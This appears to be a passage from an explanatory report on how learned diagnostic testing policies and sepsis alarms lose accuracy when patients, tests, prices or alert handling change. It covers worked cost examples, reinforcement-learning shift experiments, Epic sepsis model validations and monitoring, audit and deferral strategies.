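The mix of patients can also change while the disease stays equally common. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) calls this subpopulation shift, and gives the example of a program that learns to identify birds from the background of the picture and does well until many birds appear against an unusual one. A diagnostic program could similarly learn that young people with chest pain almost never have an infarction, and then miss more infarctions at a hospital that treats many young cocaine users, whose risk is higher.

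Now suppose that the frequency stays at 10% but the test's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The laboratory may have changed its supplier, or patients may be arriving sooner, before their troponin has risen. The policy keeps testing everyone and discharging those with a negative result. Missed cases rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000, and the expected cost per patient becomes

$$1 + (0.10 \times 0.40 \times 100) + (0.90 \times 0.20 \times 5) = 5.9$$

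Treating everyone without a test would cost 4.5. A patient who tests negative now has a 5.3% chance of disease, which is above the treatment threshold of 4.8%, so a negative result no longer justifies sending the patient home. With these costs, the test is worth ordering only if its sensitivity is above 74%.

Missing results can do similar damage even when the test is as accurate as before. If a fifth of the results arrive too late and the program treats a missing result as normal, it misses 28 patients per 1,000 instead of 10. von Kleist and colleagues point out that replacing doctors' testing habits with a learned policy also changes which results are missing. Their estimators can also correct for different ordering habits when a policy moves to a new hospital, if researchers know how that hospital orders tests, but they don't correct for differences between the hospitals' patients.

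Costs can also change. Suppose a scanner breaks down and the hospital can test only half its patients. The policy has learned to test everyone and has no rule for patients who can't have the test. If staff send the untested half home, the hospital misses 55 ill patients per 1,000, at a cost of 6.45 units per patient. If they treat the untested half, it misses 5, at a cost of 3.7 units, but 540 healthy people receive treatment. An epidemic can bring several changes at once, because more patients are ill, their symptoms may be new, and each needless admission takes a bed from someone who needs it.

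A change in prices is the easiest to correct, because the program's estimates of disease and test accuracy still hold. A hospital with policies trained at many prices, like the 190 that Yu and colleagues produced, could switch to another the same day, but someone would first have to notice the shortage and decide on the new price. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the paper on the LA-CDM system, describes an experiment in which no listed price changed by more than about 7%. A CT scan went from $1,306 to $1,325, and a blood count from $71 to $66. Diagnostic accuracy and testing costs hardly changed. But the researchers retrained the system on the new prices, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy works when prices change after training. A shortage can also raise the real cost of a test by far more than 7%.

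### Why a cheap policy may be more fragile

A policy trained to minimise cost is arguably more exposed to such changes than a classifier that receives every test result. Suppose two tests, A and B, have always agreed. The policy orders only A, because B would add to the cost without changing any decision. If A's sensitivity then falls to 0.60 while B's stays at 0.90, the policy misses 40 patients per 1,000. A classifier that receives both results, and flags anyone with a positive result on either, still misses only 10. Staff would also notice that the two tests had begun to disagree about 30 patients in every 1,000.

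The policy's own decisions also determine what it can learn about a new patient. Zhao distinguishes a prediction model, which has to be accurate for new patients, from a policy, which also has to be accurate in the situations its own actions create. The further a policy departs from past practice, the more of those situations are untested.

The argument has weaknesses. If A and B always agreed in the training data, the classifier would have had no examples from which to learn to flag a patient when only B is positive, and it might have ignored B altogether. A fault in any one of a classifier's twenty inputs can also affect its result, while a policy that uses two tests may never order the faulty one. Which is more fragile probably depends on which test changes.

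A direct comparison would train both on the same records, make one test less accurate, and count the extra missed cases. None of the diagnostic studies described so far did this. Peng and colleagues came closer by testing their model on one set of records related to its training data and two from elsewhere. Across all three, it diagnosed 47.4% of cases correctly, compared with 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and its average test cost of about $24 was the lowest of any system they compared. This suggests that a low-cost policy can remain competitive on unfamiliar data. But these averages combine familiar and unfamiliar cases, so they don't measure how much accuracy the policy lost on unfamiliar data. The study also didn't examine what happens when one test becomes less accurate.

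### Measured losses in reinforcement learning

Outside medicine, researchers have changed one condition at a time and measured how much a policy's performance fell. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes by the part of the problem that differs: the starting situation, the observations, the way the policy runs on its hardware, the effects of actions, or the rewards. It cites a benchmark in which a policy had learned to make a simulated robot run. Adding random noise to the robot's sensor readings cut its score by 84%, while noise of the same nominal size in its movements cut it by 34%. The two disturbances may not be equally severe, but the result suggests that unreliable readings can badly harm a policy that learned from clean ones.

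In their own experiments, the researchers used three learning methods to train agents to reach a target on a grid. They changed one condition after 250 attempts and let training continue for another 150. The table gives the success rate just before the change and at the end of training.

| Change | Nearest equivalent in diagnosis | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of the surroundings shifts by one cell | A test becomes less accurate | 96% → 61% | 81% → 65% | 73% → 90% |
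| Attempts begin on a different side | Different patients arrive | 96% → 48% | 81% → 81% | 73% → 62% |
| Obstacles begin to move | Illness develops differently | 96% → 91% | 81% → 44% | 73% → 40% |
| Rewards and penalties change | Prices change | 96% → 68% | 81% → 61% | 73% → 62% |

DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, coped well with moving obstacles but badly with a new starting side. PPO did the reverse of DQN on the shifted view, but it was still improving when the change came, so its rise to 90% doesn't mean that the change helped. The figures are averages of five runs that often varied widely, but they still make it hard to call any method "robust" without saying which change it is robust to. Wibowo and colleagues also classified 11 published studies of robustness and adaptation, chosen as illustrations, and none of them had tested a change in the observations. For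 a diagnostic policy, such changes would include a test becoming less accurate.

### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

The best evidence from hospitals concerns alarms that predict sepsis by calculating a risk score from whatever the record contains. They don't use reinforcement learning or order tests, so they show how a learned medical tool performs in new places without the added problem of a policy choosing its own data.

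Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, examined 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received prompt treatment from doctors. The model's ranking score was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

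Part of that gap comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from the change of hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Some of the original accuracy therefore came from flagging sepsis that doctors had already recognized.

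Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each had tuned the model on its own past patients. At each site, they found the cutoff score, on a scale from 0 to 100, that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

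| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Healthy patients flagged | Sepsis cases without a reliable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 13% | 17% | 30% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 26% | 12% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 20% | 4% | 20% |

"Healthy" here means only free of sepsis. The second version ranked patients better than the first at every site, with scores of 0.82 to 0.92. But if Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would almost certainly have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The alert burden also stayed high, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

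The last column of the table shows how ordering habits affect missed disease. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began during this unreliable period, and the study left them out. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%, though doctors may have recognised many of these patients without the model. The study also defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

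The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston. At a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model detected 62% of cases and raised six false alerts for every true one. It detected 67% of cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, although the younger group had just 54 cases. If a hospital's sepsis cases were spread equally over the study's three age groups, the model would detect about 54% of them, even if its accuracy within each group stayed the same.

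Those figures are based on one result per hospital stay. When Tuttle and colleagues judged the scores hour by hour, as staff see them, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the ranking score fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. In a simulation, an eight-hour mute lowered the score to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced important later warnings. A policy can therefore become less safe even when a hospital changes only how staff receive its advice.

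Alarms can also work well. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of another alarm system, TREWS, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, so the patients whose alerts they confirmed in that time may have differed from the others in other ways.

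### Retraining and new thresholds

Retraining on recent patients can correct for a less accurate test or a new form of the disease, but it takes time and requires confirmed diagnoses, and somebody has to check each new version before staff use it. In the grid experiments, DQN's success rate fell from 96% to a low of 17% after the view shifted, and had recovered only to 61% after 150 more attempts, the equivalent of 150 patients in a hospital.

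Retraining fails if the old policy left too many cases of the disease out of the records. At the hospital where 10% of patients are ill and the policy tests nobody, the new training data include only the missed cases that someone later discovers. If fewer than 22% of all missed cases are recorded, the disease will appear to affect fewer than 2.2% of patients, and the retrained program will again discharge everyone.

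Adjusting a threshold takes less work than retraining because the model stays the same, but it still requires local cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital would need roughly 370 patients with sepsis, which means about 11,000 hospital stays at the Boston sepsis rate.

A new threshold works well when only the frequency of disease changes. In the worked example, raising the program's assumed disease rate from 2% to 10% makes it start testing. But a threshold can't restore information that a test no longer provides. Once the test's sensitivity falls to 0.60, the best adjustment is to treat everyone. The Epic results show a milder form of this limit. Setting a separate cut-off at each site made sensitivity equal, but Michigan still flagged four times as large a share of patients without sepsis as MetroHealth did.

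### Detecting a change

A hospital can watch for a shift before it causes harm. Zhao recommends tracking patients' outcomes, how often the policy takes each action, how often clinicians overrule it, and whether data quality has changed. A substantial change should lead to a review or a return to the previous policy. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, 2024) add that an average over the whole period can hide a decline. A policy that catches 95% of cases in January and 75% in December may have the same yearly average as one that catches 85% throughout.

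Monitoring the share of positive results requires few tests but is slow to detect a fall in sensitivity. When sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 in the worked example, the share drops only from 27% to 24%. A hospital that accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 1,700 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By then the policy would have missed the disease in about 50 more people than it would have at the original sensitivity.

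Two changes can also hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe a robot that usually starts on the left. If it starts mostly on the right instead, while a fault mirrors its camera, the images look the same as before. The clinical equivalent is a test that becomes less sensitive while the disease becomes more common. If sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 17.5%, 27% of results are still positive, but missed cases rise from 10 to 70 per 1,000 patients.

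Li and Oliva (2024), in *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition*, built a detector that checks whether an individual patient's case looks unlike the training data, even when most of the measurements are missing. The testing policy uses it to favour more robust measurements. Such a detector could help with a new disease that produces unusual combinations of results. It could not identify the patients whom a failing test misses, because a false negative looks the same as a healthy person's result.

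### Testing some patients at random

Random audits can help a hospital detect a rise in disease even when the policy never tests anyone. The hospital tests a small random share of the patients the policy would discharge and follows them until their diagnosis is certain. An audit of 100 patients should find about two cases if 2% are ill and about ten if 10% are ill. If the hospital raises an alarm at six or more cases, it would detect the higher rate 94% of the time and raise a false alarm at the lower rate less than 2% of the time.

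The hospital has to choose how many missed cases to accept before the alarm. If 10% of patients are ill and the hospital audits 5%, it reaches 100 audits after 2,000 patients, by which time the policy will have missed about 190 ill people. Auditing 20% reduces that to about 40. While only 2% are ill, each audited patient costs 0.18 units more than a discharged one, plus the cost of follow-up, so auditing adds little cost when the test is a blood test.

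Using a model to pick the most informative patients for audit may not improve on choosing them at random. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) tested model-guided selection for evaluating classifiers after a shift. When the model had learned only from the original data, this did no better than random selection, and the researchers had to keep updating the model with new results. Random audits also give every patient some chance of each audited test, which von Kleist and colleagues' methods need for evaluating the next policy.

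Audits can miss harm when it is rare. A hospital would need about 2,400 audits to detect a rise from 2 to 5 missed cases per 1,000 discharged patients. Audits also miss harm if they rely on the same faulty test as the policy, so the follow-up has to use other evidence.

### Preparing for the worst case

Designers can also train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst conditions they consider plausible. In the worked example, protecting against a change in disease frequency adds little cost. If anywhere from 2% to 10% of patients may be ill, testing everyone never costs more than 2.9 units per patient, and it costs only 0.18 more than necessary if the true figure is 2%. Protecting against a failing test adds much more. If sensitivity may be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, testing everyone could cost as much as 5.9 units, so the policy treats everyone instead, at a cost of 4.5. As long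 as the test still works, the hospital incurs 1.6 units more per patient than necessary and treats 900 healthy people per 1,000 patients instead of 180.

The protection covers only the changes designers thought of. A policy trained for any disease frequency from 2% to 10% would keep testing everyone after the test's sensitivity fell, and would miss 40 patients per 1,000. Zhao warns that a worst case gives "false comfort" if it leaves out the change that actually happens.

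A less cautious approach is to train a policy under many conditions and give it the current condition as an input. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) tried this in a simulation of treatment for high blood pressure and diabetes, varying how intensively the clinic carried out care. A policy that used this setting lowered blood pressure by 13.9 points at the middle setting, compared with 11.3 for one that ignored it. At higher settings it recommended more aggressive treatment, while the other policy's results barely changed. The simulation was simple and concerned treatment, not diagnosis. The approach also requires measuring the condition, which is easy for staffing levels but hard for an unnoticed loss of sensitivity.

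### Deferral and expired guarantees

A program can hand unfamiliar cases to a clinician. If it defers 20% of 200 patients a day and each deferred patient takes 15 minutes, clinicians spend 10 hours a day on them. If an epidemic raises the share to 40%, when clinicians have the least time to spare, they spend 20 hours.

Deferral also depends on the program estimating its own uncertainty correctly. After the fall in sensitivity, the program would still estimate a 1.4% risk of disease after a negative result, so it would confidently discharge the patients whose disease it missed. In one real case, LA-CDM quickly became confident in a wrong diagnosis for a patient with an inflamed gallbladder, and it requested tests that did not exist. A rule that deferred only when the system was uncertain would not have helped this patient.

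Statistical guarantees on deferral have a similar weakness. The check for CROS, the system that decides when to stop testing, is valid only for patients from the same population as the sample it used. In one run, CROS did much better on appendicitis and bowel obstruction than on most other conditions. If a hospital sent those two groups straight to the surgeons, the error rate among the remaining automatic diagnoses would be 26%, over the 25% limit, even though CROS would be just as accurate for each disease. A hospital could repeat the check on its own patients, which took 367 confirmed diagnoses in that study, but it would have to do so again whenever its patients or tests changed.
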